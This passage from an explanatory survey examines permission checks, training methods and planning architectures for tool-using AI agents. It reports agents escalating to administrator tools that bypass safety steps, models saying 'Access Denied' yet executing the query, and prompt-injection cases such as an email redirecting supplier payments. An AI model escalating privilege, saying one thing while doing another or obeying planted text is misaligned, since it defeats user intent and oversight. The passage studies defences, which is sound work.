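If the shop leaves the refund tool off the list for customers, its name and description never enter the model's input, and no wording of the request can make the tool look like the best match. Uppala's MCP proxy filters tools when they are listed. At that stage there are no arguments to check, so AWS's check for agents, which became generally available in March 2026, lists a tool if the caller could use it under any circumstances. A staff member therefore sees the refund tool even though a refund of 150 euros will fail. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* warns that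 listing a tool does not guarantee that a later call to it will succeed.

AWS also argues that filtering removes a whole class of risk, since a model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been shown. This holds only if the model can't get the tool's name another way, but it could generate an obvious name like "issue_refund", or a customer could type the name into the chat. Filtering therefore still requires the runtime to check each call and refuse tools that are not on the caller's list.

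A check made when the agent calls a tool can use the call's arguments and the current facts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and four other agencies, warns that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up. For example, if a staff member loses refund rights at noon, a conversation that began at eleven still has the refund tool in its input, and only a check on the call itself will detect the change.

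Developers must also choose where in the system to put that check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six positions, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the data. A guard near the model can use more information about the task, but other code may call the tools without going through it. A check in the service itself is much harder to bypass, but it often has only the runtime's credential and can't identify the person behind the request. The survey recommends several layers of checks. OWASP recommends that the downstream system make the access decision and run each action in the context of the specific user, which supplies the missing $u$.

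### What common frameworks do by default

Many developers build agents on a framework that already contains the loop from model to tool. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of two general frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The audit looked for code that, by default, checks the actual argument values in each call against a policy and refuses any call that violates it.

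LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let the model supply the arguments for a tool call. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name and run it with those arguments, usually after checking their form. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes the arguments on. Stripe's toolkit restricts which actions an agent can take and can run under an API key with limited permissions, but within those limits it forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them.

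Developers can add an approval step or their own check to the general frameworks, so these findings apply to the defaults. Mellafe Zuvic reports no specific vulnerability and did not examine the internals of Stripe's remote server. All three do limit which tools an agent has, and a developer could easily mistake that limit for an access decision on each call.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and applies five stages in order:

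1. **Scope:** the policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization:** if the policy has a list of permitted values for an argument, such as verified payout accounts, the model's value must be on it.
3. **Money ceiling:** an amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. **Idempotency:** some tools require a key from trusted context that identifies the request, so that a repeated call does not pay twice.
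5. **Default deny:** only a call that passes every stage may run, and an error in the check counts as a refusal.

In the main demonstration, a fixed model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code executed the call against a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate blocked the identical call at the authorization stage. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 handwritten evasions, which included look-alike characters, wrong data types and odd amounts. An earlier prototype had allowed an amount of NaN ("not a number") because it checked only whether the amount exceeded a ceiling, and that comparison is always false for NaN.

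An attacking model, GLM-5.2, then had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. In a simulated payment conversation, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten of its trials, and none went through.

The evasion tests are evidence that the code does what its author intended on those inputs. They are weaker evidence about how often it refuses legitimate calls. All ten harmless calls passed, but a sample that small is consistent with a wrongful refusal rate of up to 31% (the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval).

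ScopeGate also addresses only part of the shop's problem. Mellafe Zuvic designed it to guard against hostile content that an agent reads, and the published algorithm does not check the caller's role. It receives trusted context but reads only the idempotency key from it. If everyone shared one policy, a customer's 30-euro refund would pass the same stages as a staff member's. To treat them differently, a developer would have to load a separate policy for each role or add a condition on $u$, as in the refund rule above. The algorithm also skips arguments that the policy does not constrain, so a hidden parameter like those in HALLPERM would pass unless the tool itself rejected it.

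### Objections

A check is only as good as the policy it enforces. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest with a $5,000 bounty for attacks on an agent. Social engineering succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Uchibeke works for the company behind the check, but the permissive result is hardly favorable to it, since the check protected very little when its rules were loose, even though it was deterministic.

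Tight rules are hard to write, and language models make errors of their own when given the task. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model asked to write such rules in one step got the denial wrong in 62.5% of the policies that should forbid something. The model left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. In a typical error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" became a rule for every nurse. A syntax check will not catch this error because the resulting rule is valid code.

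Automated analysis finds some of these faults. AWS translates Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and can detect rules that allow everything, rules that allow nothing, and pairs that conflict. It can also compare versions of a rule. In one example, the analysis shows that adding a condition to an exception makes a rule more permissive, although the change looks like a restriction. The new version allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused. The analysis can't detect that an administrator meant to admit only one nurse if the rule consistently admits them all.

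Mellafe Zuvic would keep model output out of policies entirely, even while people are drafting them. The argument from $M$ and $P$ does not require a rule that strict. A caller's message can't influence a draft that an administrator finished last month. The danger there is error, which a person can look for by testing cases that the policy should refuse. The stricter position makes sense where the model drafts rules from text that an outsider controls, such as the tool descriptions of a third-party MCP server.

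Roles can be too coarse even when the policy is correct. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a "support assistant" role, which covers permissions that should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Adding these attributes to the check helps as long as a trusted system records them. Often no system records the purpose of a call, so the check must either refuse too much or rely on a description from the model it is supposed to control. The shop cannot look up in a database whether a parcel really arrived broken. In such cases $P$ can cap the loss, but someone or something else has to judge the claim.

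Passing hard cases to a person is common, but it only postpones the access decision and protects less than it seems to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Those who could set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then proposed actions beyond its assigned task, these participants approved 133 of the 199 referred to them. They were members of the public in an eleven-minute exercise with no attacker, and trained staff may do better.

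Tools can also carry the wrong label. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category and blocked 4% of those that did not. When the model classified ten deliberately difficult tools again, five received different action labels. The test set included many ambiguous tools, so the typical error rate may be lower, but a wrong label defeats the check on every call to that tool. Developers can limit the damage by labelling privileged tools by hand and blocking any tool without a label.

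General tools, such as a shell that can run any command on a computer, cause the most trouble. Refusing a tool that reads the configuration file doesn't protect the file if a shell command can still print it. *CAGE* (2026) describes a similar gap in the automatic permission mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a stress test found that the same change could be made through a tool the mode's classifier did not evaluate. Inspecting the arguments helps only partly, because a shell's argument can be a whole program and no general method can predict what every program will do.

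OWASP recommends replacing open-ended tools, such as a shell, with narrow ones, such as a tool that only writes a file. A coding agent can't always manage without a shell. In that case, access has to be checked at the resource. The runtime can start the shell under an operating-system account with the caller's own rights, and the operating system will refuse to open any file the caller isn't allowed to open, whatever the command looks like. This works for files and network connections, but the operating system can't tell whether the caller is allowed to send an email that the agent is about to send.

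### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee is that no privileged tool runs for a caller whom the policy refuses, whatever text the model has read. It doesn't extend to a hijacked call that the caller is entitled to make. It holds under these conditions:

- Every route to the privileged effect goes through the check, including shells, other agents and direct connections. AWS's gateway evaluates only MCP tools, for instance, and always allows requests for the prompts and resources that MCP servers also offer.
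- The caller's identity comes from authentication and reaches the check intact. Uppala and Uchibeke both assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, the keys are irrelevant: an update agent deletes firewall logs for an insider outside the privileged IT group, because the system consults the agent's permissions and not the insider's.
- Neither the model nor the caller can write the policy or the state behind the ruling, even indirectly. If customers can have the agent edit their profile, and the check reads the customer's tier from that profile, persuasion has found a way into $s$.
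- The check runs on every call, examines the same values that the tool will use, and refuses when it can't reach a decision.
- The policy matches what the organization intends, and each tool does only what its label and description state.

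## The case for training models to respect permissions

A permission check determines which tools an agent may use for a caller, but the model chooses among them. Suppose a member of the shop's support staff asks the agent to correct the address on one order. The staff member is entitled to use two tools that would fix it, so the check allows both. One edits a single order, while the other runs administrator commands on the whole database, where a mistake could damage every order in the shop.

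Researchers who favour training argue that a developer can write a rule for each tool but can't list in advance the least powerful tool that can handle each possible request. Something has to choose the tool when the request arrives, and the model is already reading the request.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, make a similar point about information. Access control determines whether a document reaches the model, but not what the model writes from it. Their method trains a small set of extra parameters that shift the model's activations according to the caller's permission level. In tests on a healthcare dataset with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 0% to 2.5% of answers revealed restricted information. A permission level in that dataset is a list of data fields, so a runtime could also have removed the forbidden fields before they reached the model. The argument is stronger for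 free text, where one sentence can contain both permitted and restricted information.

### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), from OpenAI, describes the best-known training of this kind. The paper compares the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full system rights, whoever wrote it. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools.

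A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would be safe from many attacks but of little use. The operator of a car-sales bot, for example, would want it to follow a customer's lower-ranked request to speak Spanish. The training data therefore covered both compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

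Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working, and left open whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes agents.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's main follow-up, write the ranking as a procedure. It starts with $S_0$, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If $A_i$ is the set of responses that role $i$ accepts, the responses still allowed after role $i$ are

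$$S_i = S_{i-1} \cap A_i,$$

unless that would leave none, in which case $S_i = S_{i-1}$.

A model that follows the instruction hierarchy obeys an instruction only if it can also obey every higher-priority instruction. Suppose a shop's instructions limit refunds to staff and state that the current caller is a customer. Issuing a refund would violate those instructions, so the model ignores the customer's demand for one. If the instructions don't mention who may have a refund, the demand doesn't conflict with them, and even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will call the refund tool.

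Guo and colleagues taught the procedure with reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the responses that earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong: a task may be too hard for reasons unrelated to rank, a model acting as judge may misgrade the response, and the trained model may learn to refuse everything. The researchers therefore chose simple tasks, such as answering only "Yes" or "No" while a lower-ranked message asks for something else. Short Python programs graded the responses, and some tasks counted a refusal as a failure. A second model wrote the attacks, tested them on the model being trained, and revised them.

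This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a separate exercise, 127 people earned bounties for breaking the models. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained one (an average of 52, compared with 33). When the researchers trained the model without the tasks that penalize refusal, robustness rose slightly to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests properly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The full training also made the model somewhat worse in ordinary use, as its win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

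These gains are real, but they were measured against the attacks in the tests. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate rose as training continued. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the trained hierarchy brittle, citing evaluations of proprietary models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks in IH-Challenge also concern things like banned words, output formats and secret PINs, and none involves deciding whether a particular caller may use a particular tool.

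OpenAI's ranking puts the customer and the manager on the same level, but researchers have since developed rankings with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels, including one between the operator and the user for the individual user's settings, including permissions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, let the runtime attach a privilege number to any piece of text, so that an administrator's message in a group chat can outrank a member's.

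The test of this idea used 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels and no attacker. Many of the conflicts were over code style, such as how far to indent a line. GPT-5.4 passed about 40% of the tasks, and none of the models tested reached 50%. One mistake fails the whole task. A coding task has six winning style instructions on average, and a model that followed each one 86% of the time, independently, would get all six right in only about 40% of tasks. But changing the format of the privilege numbers lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, even though a permission shouldn't depend on how it is written.

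### An authorization step in the model's reasoning

Ranking instructions handles permissions indirectly. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the model to make the access decision itself, in writing, before it does anything else. They consider external filters too rigid for systems that serve many users with changing rights.

In their design, the runtime puts the caller's permission labels and each tool's labels into the operator's part of the input. The model then writes a short authorization trace in three steps. It names the tool that the request needs and the permissions attached to it, states the caller's permissions, and compares the two. Only then does it produce a tool call or a refusal. If $X$ is the input, $T$ the trace and $Y$ the final output, the model's probabilities factor as

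$$\pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X) = \pi_\theta(T \mid X) \cdot \pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T),$$

so the output depends on the trace as well as on the input.

The researchers built the training data by varying the caller's labels on ordinary tasks. When the labels cover everything the task needs, the model learns to write a matching trace and carry out the task. When the caller holds the wrong labels, or only a "public" label, it learns to write a trace that ends in refusal. They used plain supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce example outputs.

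For tool calls, they used Mobile-Actions, a Google dataset of phone commands. They labelled each tool by what it accesses (the system, information or communication) and by whether it reads or writes. The table gives accuracy on 640 test commands from callers with the necessary permissions.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chain-of-Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
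| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 95.8% | 96.1% |

The authorization step therefore barely hindered authorized callers. The models refused nearly every request from callers without the permissions. Li and colleagues counted any reply containing "Sorry" as a refusal, which is a weak measure alone because a model can apologize and still make the call. But accuracy on unauthorized requests also fell to nearly zero, so the models had generally stopped producing the correct call.

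They tested resistance to attack only on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, not on tool calls. When the caller held the wrong labels, no attack succeeded on more than 0.3% of questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was weaker against callers with only the public label. It answered 6.5% of their questions with no attack, and 9.1% when the prompt restricted the style of the answer.

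A further experiment tested whether the trace controls the output. The researchers edited the traces of the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, for example by writing in a mismatch where the caller had valid permission, and refusals rose from 0% to 100%. This link is much stronger than the one Chen and colleagues found in models without such training, whose verdict on an action had little effect on what they preferred to do next. The reported edits all turned permission into refusal. If a forged match makes the model act just as reliably, an attacker could trigger an unauthorized action simply by getting the model to write one.

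For tool calls, it is hard to see why the model should make this decision at all. If $C_u$ is the caller's set of labels and $C_{req}$ the set that the task requires, the rule is

$$C_{req} \subseteq C_u.$$

The runtime supplies both the caller's labels and the tools' labels, so once the model has named a tool, ordinary code can compare them without error. Training helps more when the model answers from its own knowledge, because there is no tool call to check and deciding which restricted subject a question belongs to takes judgment.

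### Prompting, verification and fine-tuning compared

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of getting models to apply database permissions. They defined four roles for each database in Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases. The first role can read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns, and the fourth very little. If the caller's role permits it, the model must turn the question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Otherwise, it must refuse.

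In the simplest setup, one model received the question, the role and the policy and did the whole job. In the second, one model wrote the query and another, the verifier, compared it with the policy. The third used a single model fine-tuned on Spider examples labeled with the correct decisions.

The scores below are $F_1$ scores for refusals, which combine precision (the share of refusals that were correct) with recall (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused). A perfect score is 1. The first two columns of scores are from prompts without worked examples.

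| Model and test set | Prompt only | Separate verifier | Fine-tuned on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, Spider | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B, BIRD | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning gave the best results on the kind of database the models had trained on. It also made them more useful. On Spider, the fine-tuned Mistral answered 75.6% of permitted queries correctly, compared with 23.2% for Mistral with a verifier but no fine-tuning. On BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies, most of the advantage in refusals disappeared. Even on Spider, the fine-tuned Mistral's recall was 0.93, so it let through about 7% of forbidden requests in a test that included no attempts to trick it.

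The verifier's results look more portable, but they depend heavily on which model does the checking. The main comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than Llama or Mistral. When Llama 3.1 checked its own queries on Spider, it scored 0.66, lower than the 0.71 it achieved with a prompt alone. A developer who can run only small models would gain little from adding a second one as a verifier.

Every approach did worse with longer policies. On BIRD, as the average policy grew from about 2,700 characters to 22,700, the verifier's $F_1$ dropped from 0.90 to 0.69 and the fine-tuned Mistral's from 0.77 to 0.55. (The precision and recall printed for Mistral under long policies give an $F_1$ of 0.46, not 0.55.) Klisura and colleagues also report that the verifier wrongly permitted 33% of queries under long policies, but in the same table it refused 97% of forbidden requests. Those figures can't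 both be right, so it is uncertain how often the verifier permitted queries it should have refused.

Smaller models such as Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway. The agent in Kim's example similarly refused in words but still made the tool calls.

The researchers generated the correct answers for scoring with a deterministic program that compared each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions. For SQL, then, code can already make the decisions the models were learning to approximate, and a database with the same permissions would reject a forbidden query by itself. Klisura and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend combining permission-aware models with external checks.

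### Choosing among tools the caller may use

The case for training is stronger where every available tool is permitted. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for this situation. Its 544 scenarios cover eight areas, including databases, education and healthcare, and none involves an attacker. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary request and six simulated tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. Any of the six can complete the task. Two language models had to agree that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

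At step $i$ of task $x$, let $\mathcal{U}_i(x)$ be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and $p(t)$ the privilege of tool $t$. Choosing a tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in \mathcal{U}_i(x) \text{ with } p(t_\ell) < p(t_h).$$

The benchmark's over-privileged tool use rate is the share of cases in which the agent uses a higher-privilege tool while a lower-privilege one remains untried.

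Each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and works on the second. The higher-privilege tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, enough to retry a tool or try all three lower-privilege ones.

Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use was 64.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 55.9%. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's cases came after errors. It chose a higher-privilege tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one of the published examples, the smaller Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with a message that its gateway was briefly unreachable and the call should be retried. Instead of retrying, the model called an administrator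 tool, which enrolled the student and returned the message "Constraints bypassed".

The kind of privilege also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B used tools that skipped a safety or approval step in 74.1% of the scenarios that offered them, tools with administrator authority in 72.7%, and tools that affected more people or systems than necessary in 28.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer tools that remove obstacles to the task.

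It would be harsh to call all of this disobedience, because the agent's standard instructions don't mention privilege and allow it to try other tools after a failure. The tool descriptions also avoid words such as "dangerous" or "recommended", so the model has to infer a tool's power from its name and function. MCP servers can attach hints about what a tool does, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them. Still, an agent that switches to administrator access because of a dropped connection takes a risk that its user probably didn't intend.

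### Training for the lower privilege

Yang and colleagues first tried instructing the models to prefer minimal privilege, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. This lowered over-privileged use, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail.

They then trained three Qwen3 models in two stages. In the first, the models learned from 1,994 examples in which a much larger Qwen model compared the tools' permissions, recognized errors as temporary and stayed with the lower-privilege tools. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 1,199 other requests. For each request the model produced eight attempts, and training favoured those that scored better than the rest of the group. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and efficiency, the reward for an attempt was

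$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{task completed with lower-privilege tools only,} \\ 0.3 & \text{higher privilege used after trying every lower-privilege tool,} \\ -1 & \text{higher privilege used before that,} \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that fails without escalating therefore still earns more reward than one that succeeds by escalating early. The first stage proved necessary for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that reasons before acting and the only model on which the researchers tried skipping that stage. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, the model's reward collapsed to almost zero.

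After both stages, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking at 18.9%. General ability declined slightly. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 81.6 to 81.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 96.0 to 95.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest drop was in Qwen3-4B's score on MetaTool, a test of tool use, which fell from 79.4 to 76.1.

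None of the training scenarios appeared in the benchmark, but in both training and the benchmark, lower-privilege tools failed once and then worked, so a model could do well by learning to retry. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) offers a harder test, because it trained an agent in a different environment and then ran it on ToolPrivBench. Under the standard instructions, the trained agent's rate of over-privileged tool use was about the same as the original model's (45.0% compared with 45.2%). With an added instruction to use low privilege, the trained agent's rate was somewhat lower (37.9% compared with 41.2%), so some of what it had learned carried over, but only with that instruction.

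### Does general safety training carry over?

Training models to refuse harmful requests might also make them careful with powerful tools, which would take less work than training them separately to respect permissions. Yang and colleagues tested this possibility with AgentAlign, an existing method that trains agents on examples of harmful tool use.

| Model | Harmful score before and after | Over-privileged use before and after |
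|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 67.4 → 10.5 | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.9 → 6.7 | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The harmful score comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests to agents, and lower is better. AgentAlign lowered this score on both models, as intended. Over-privileged use fell slightly in one model and rose by ten points in the other. With 544 scenarios, ten points is more than chance in the choice of scenarios would normally produce. The comparison shows that training can make agents much better at refusing harmful requests without eliminating over-privileged use. It doesn't show that safety training increases such use, because it covers only two models and another training run might have shifted either figure.

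A plausible reason is that examples of refusal contain little about how to carry out a legitimate request. AgentAlign raised Qwen's refusal rate on AgentHarm from 21.6% to 85.8%, but in ToolPrivBench the requests and tools are all legitimate, so the agent has nothing to refuse and has to decide how to do the work.

### Training together with a permission check

Training can make bad tool calls rarer, but none of these methods gives a bound on failures that holds for every input. That is tolerable when the model chooses between two permitted tools. But when the tool issues refunds that only staff may authorize, even a low failure rate is a risk because an attacker can keep trying.

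Most researchers working on training models to respect permissions don't claim that it can replace external checks. Wallace and colleagues call their training complementary to external safeguards, such as asking a user to approve an action. Yang and colleagues describe their question as "orthogonal" to external access control, because they study choices among tools that the agent already has permission to use. Li and colleagues come closest to proposing a replacement. They complain that external filters are rigid, which is a reason to add judgement inside the model but not to remove a check that works.

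Training and permission checks also complement each other. An agent that takes account of its caller's permissions will make fewer calls that the check refuses, and it can tell the customer at the start that refunds need a member of staff. If it usually picks the narrower tool, its mistakes do less damage, even when the caller is allowed to use the broader one.

A runtime check could enforce some of the behaviour that ToolPrivBench rewards. The runtime keeps a record of past calls, so a rule could refuse the administrator tool until the ordinary enrolment tool has failed twice. To write that rule, the developer has to know in advance that one tool can stand in for the other. No rule contains that knowledge for a new combination of tools or a request nobody foresaw, so the agent's choice then depends on the model's judgement.

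## The case for limiting harm when an entitled caller's agent is hijacked

Suppose an administrator manages the web shop's suppliers. Her agent has two tools, one that reads the shop's inbox and one that changes the bank account to which the shop pays a supplier. She asks the agent to list the invoices due this week. One email in the inbox, sent by a stranger, contains text meant to make an agent replace a supplier's account number with the stranger's.

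The model reads the email and calls the account tool. The permission check allows the call because the administrator has signed in, her role may use the tool, and the arguments are a real supplier and a valid account number. As a result, the supplier's next payment goes to the stranger.

None of those facts shows whether the administrator wanted the change. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, build the missing fact into a definition. If $T_q$ is the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request $q$, an action $\tau$ is a privilege escalation when

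$$\tau \notin T_q.$$

They concede that a system often can't know $T_q$ in advance, so a defence needs a substitute for it.

For the invoice list, the runtime could withhold the account tool, since the job needs only the inbox. But if the administrator instead asks the agent to update the bank details of every supplier who has written about a new account, the agent needs both tools and has to take the account numbers from emails. The stranger then only has to supply a value for an action the administrator requested, rather than get the agent to add an action.

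### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in March 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that calls the tools. A separate quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, so it can only return values such as a date or a name. An interpreter runs the program and keeps those values in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.

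*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only paths that were in the plan, and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. An email can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. The program for the invoice list doesn't need a call to the account tool, so there is no such call for the stranger's text to trigger.

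The program for the account update does include that call, with a variable for the account number. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the danger in a simulated smart home. The owner asked a CaMeL agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Hostile text in the message supplied a different ID. The agent ran the plan exactly as written and gave the attacker access.

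CaMeL has a second layer for such cases. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they label data rather than carry authority as Hardy's capabilities do.) Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The shop could write a policy that refuses any account number taken from an outside email. That would stop the stranger, but it would also block emailed updates from suppliers who really have changed banks.

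Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured both layers in *The LLMbda Calculus*, using the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday jobs and plants attacks in the data they read. They ran 16 tasks three times each without attacks, then combined every task with nine attacks. They also tested their own agent, Randori, whose plan can specify in advance a particular piece of outside data to trust.

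| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

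(The totals for CaMeL are lower because some of its attacked runs did not finish.)

Most of the protection came from planning first. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the task would never contain, like the account change in the invoice list. This protection depends on a narrow plan. For a task that required reading a file and following its instructions precisely, the model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tool ran. Two of the five successful attacks on CaMeL occurred in that task.

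Turning the policies on stopped every attack in the completed runs but cut the number of finished tasks by nearly half. With only 16 tasks, the 95% interval around the 37.5% completion rate is wide, from about 11% to 64%, but both models lost a similar share. Garby and colleagues also cite a different system, TypeGuard, which completed 8 of 21 messaging tasks, down from 15, when its developers enabled comparable policies.

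Randori avoided most of that loss because its plans could accept outside data where the task required it. Its two failures came from the same combination of task and attack, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file and the attack replaced the file's contents. When Garby and colleagues removed the option to trust outside data, they blocked this attack too, but Randori then completed fewer tasks. They think no defence based on where data came from can handle this case, because the user had told the agent to obey the file. The account update has the same difficulty if an email is the shop's only source for the new number.

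Garby and colleagues also found places where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a value's tag. They proved that their own interpreter has no such gaps, and they wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Committing to a plan lowers task success even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies off on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to solve together. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result, when the plan was already fixed. Developers also have to document the exact structure of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code for data that it hasn't seen.

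The guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. In a test with three CaMeL agents, the first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained hostile text. The coordinating agent included a summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction and emailed the details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with separate channels.

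### Prompt Flow Integrity: references in place of text

An agent may learn from a supplier's email that it needs to look up an order, a step nobody could have planned for. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), which lets an agent choose each step as it goes and splits the agent in two. The trusted agent has all the user's privileges but doesn't see untrusted text. The runtime gives it a reference such as "#DATA0" in place of each untrusted result.

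The trusted agent can pass the reference to a tool, and the runtime fills in the real value. It can also send the reference to an untrusted agent, which reads the text with few privileges or none, extracts what the trusted agent asked for, and returns the answer as another reference. PFI alerts the user and waits for approval before a reference reaches a privileged tool or the trusted agent treats outside text as instructions.

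For the account update, the administrator would see an alert with the new account number, the email it came from and the tool about to receive the number. By default, the invoice list would also raise an alert, because PFI treats a final answer containing outside text as a privileged operation.

Kim and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on AgentDojo, which they extended with false data and phishing links. Attacks affected 39% to 81% of tasks without PFI and none with it. The researchers counted an attack as defeated whenever PFI raised an alert, reasoning that the user might refuse, so the result shows only that no attack in the test succeeded without an alert. How many would succeed in use depends on how people respond to the alerts.

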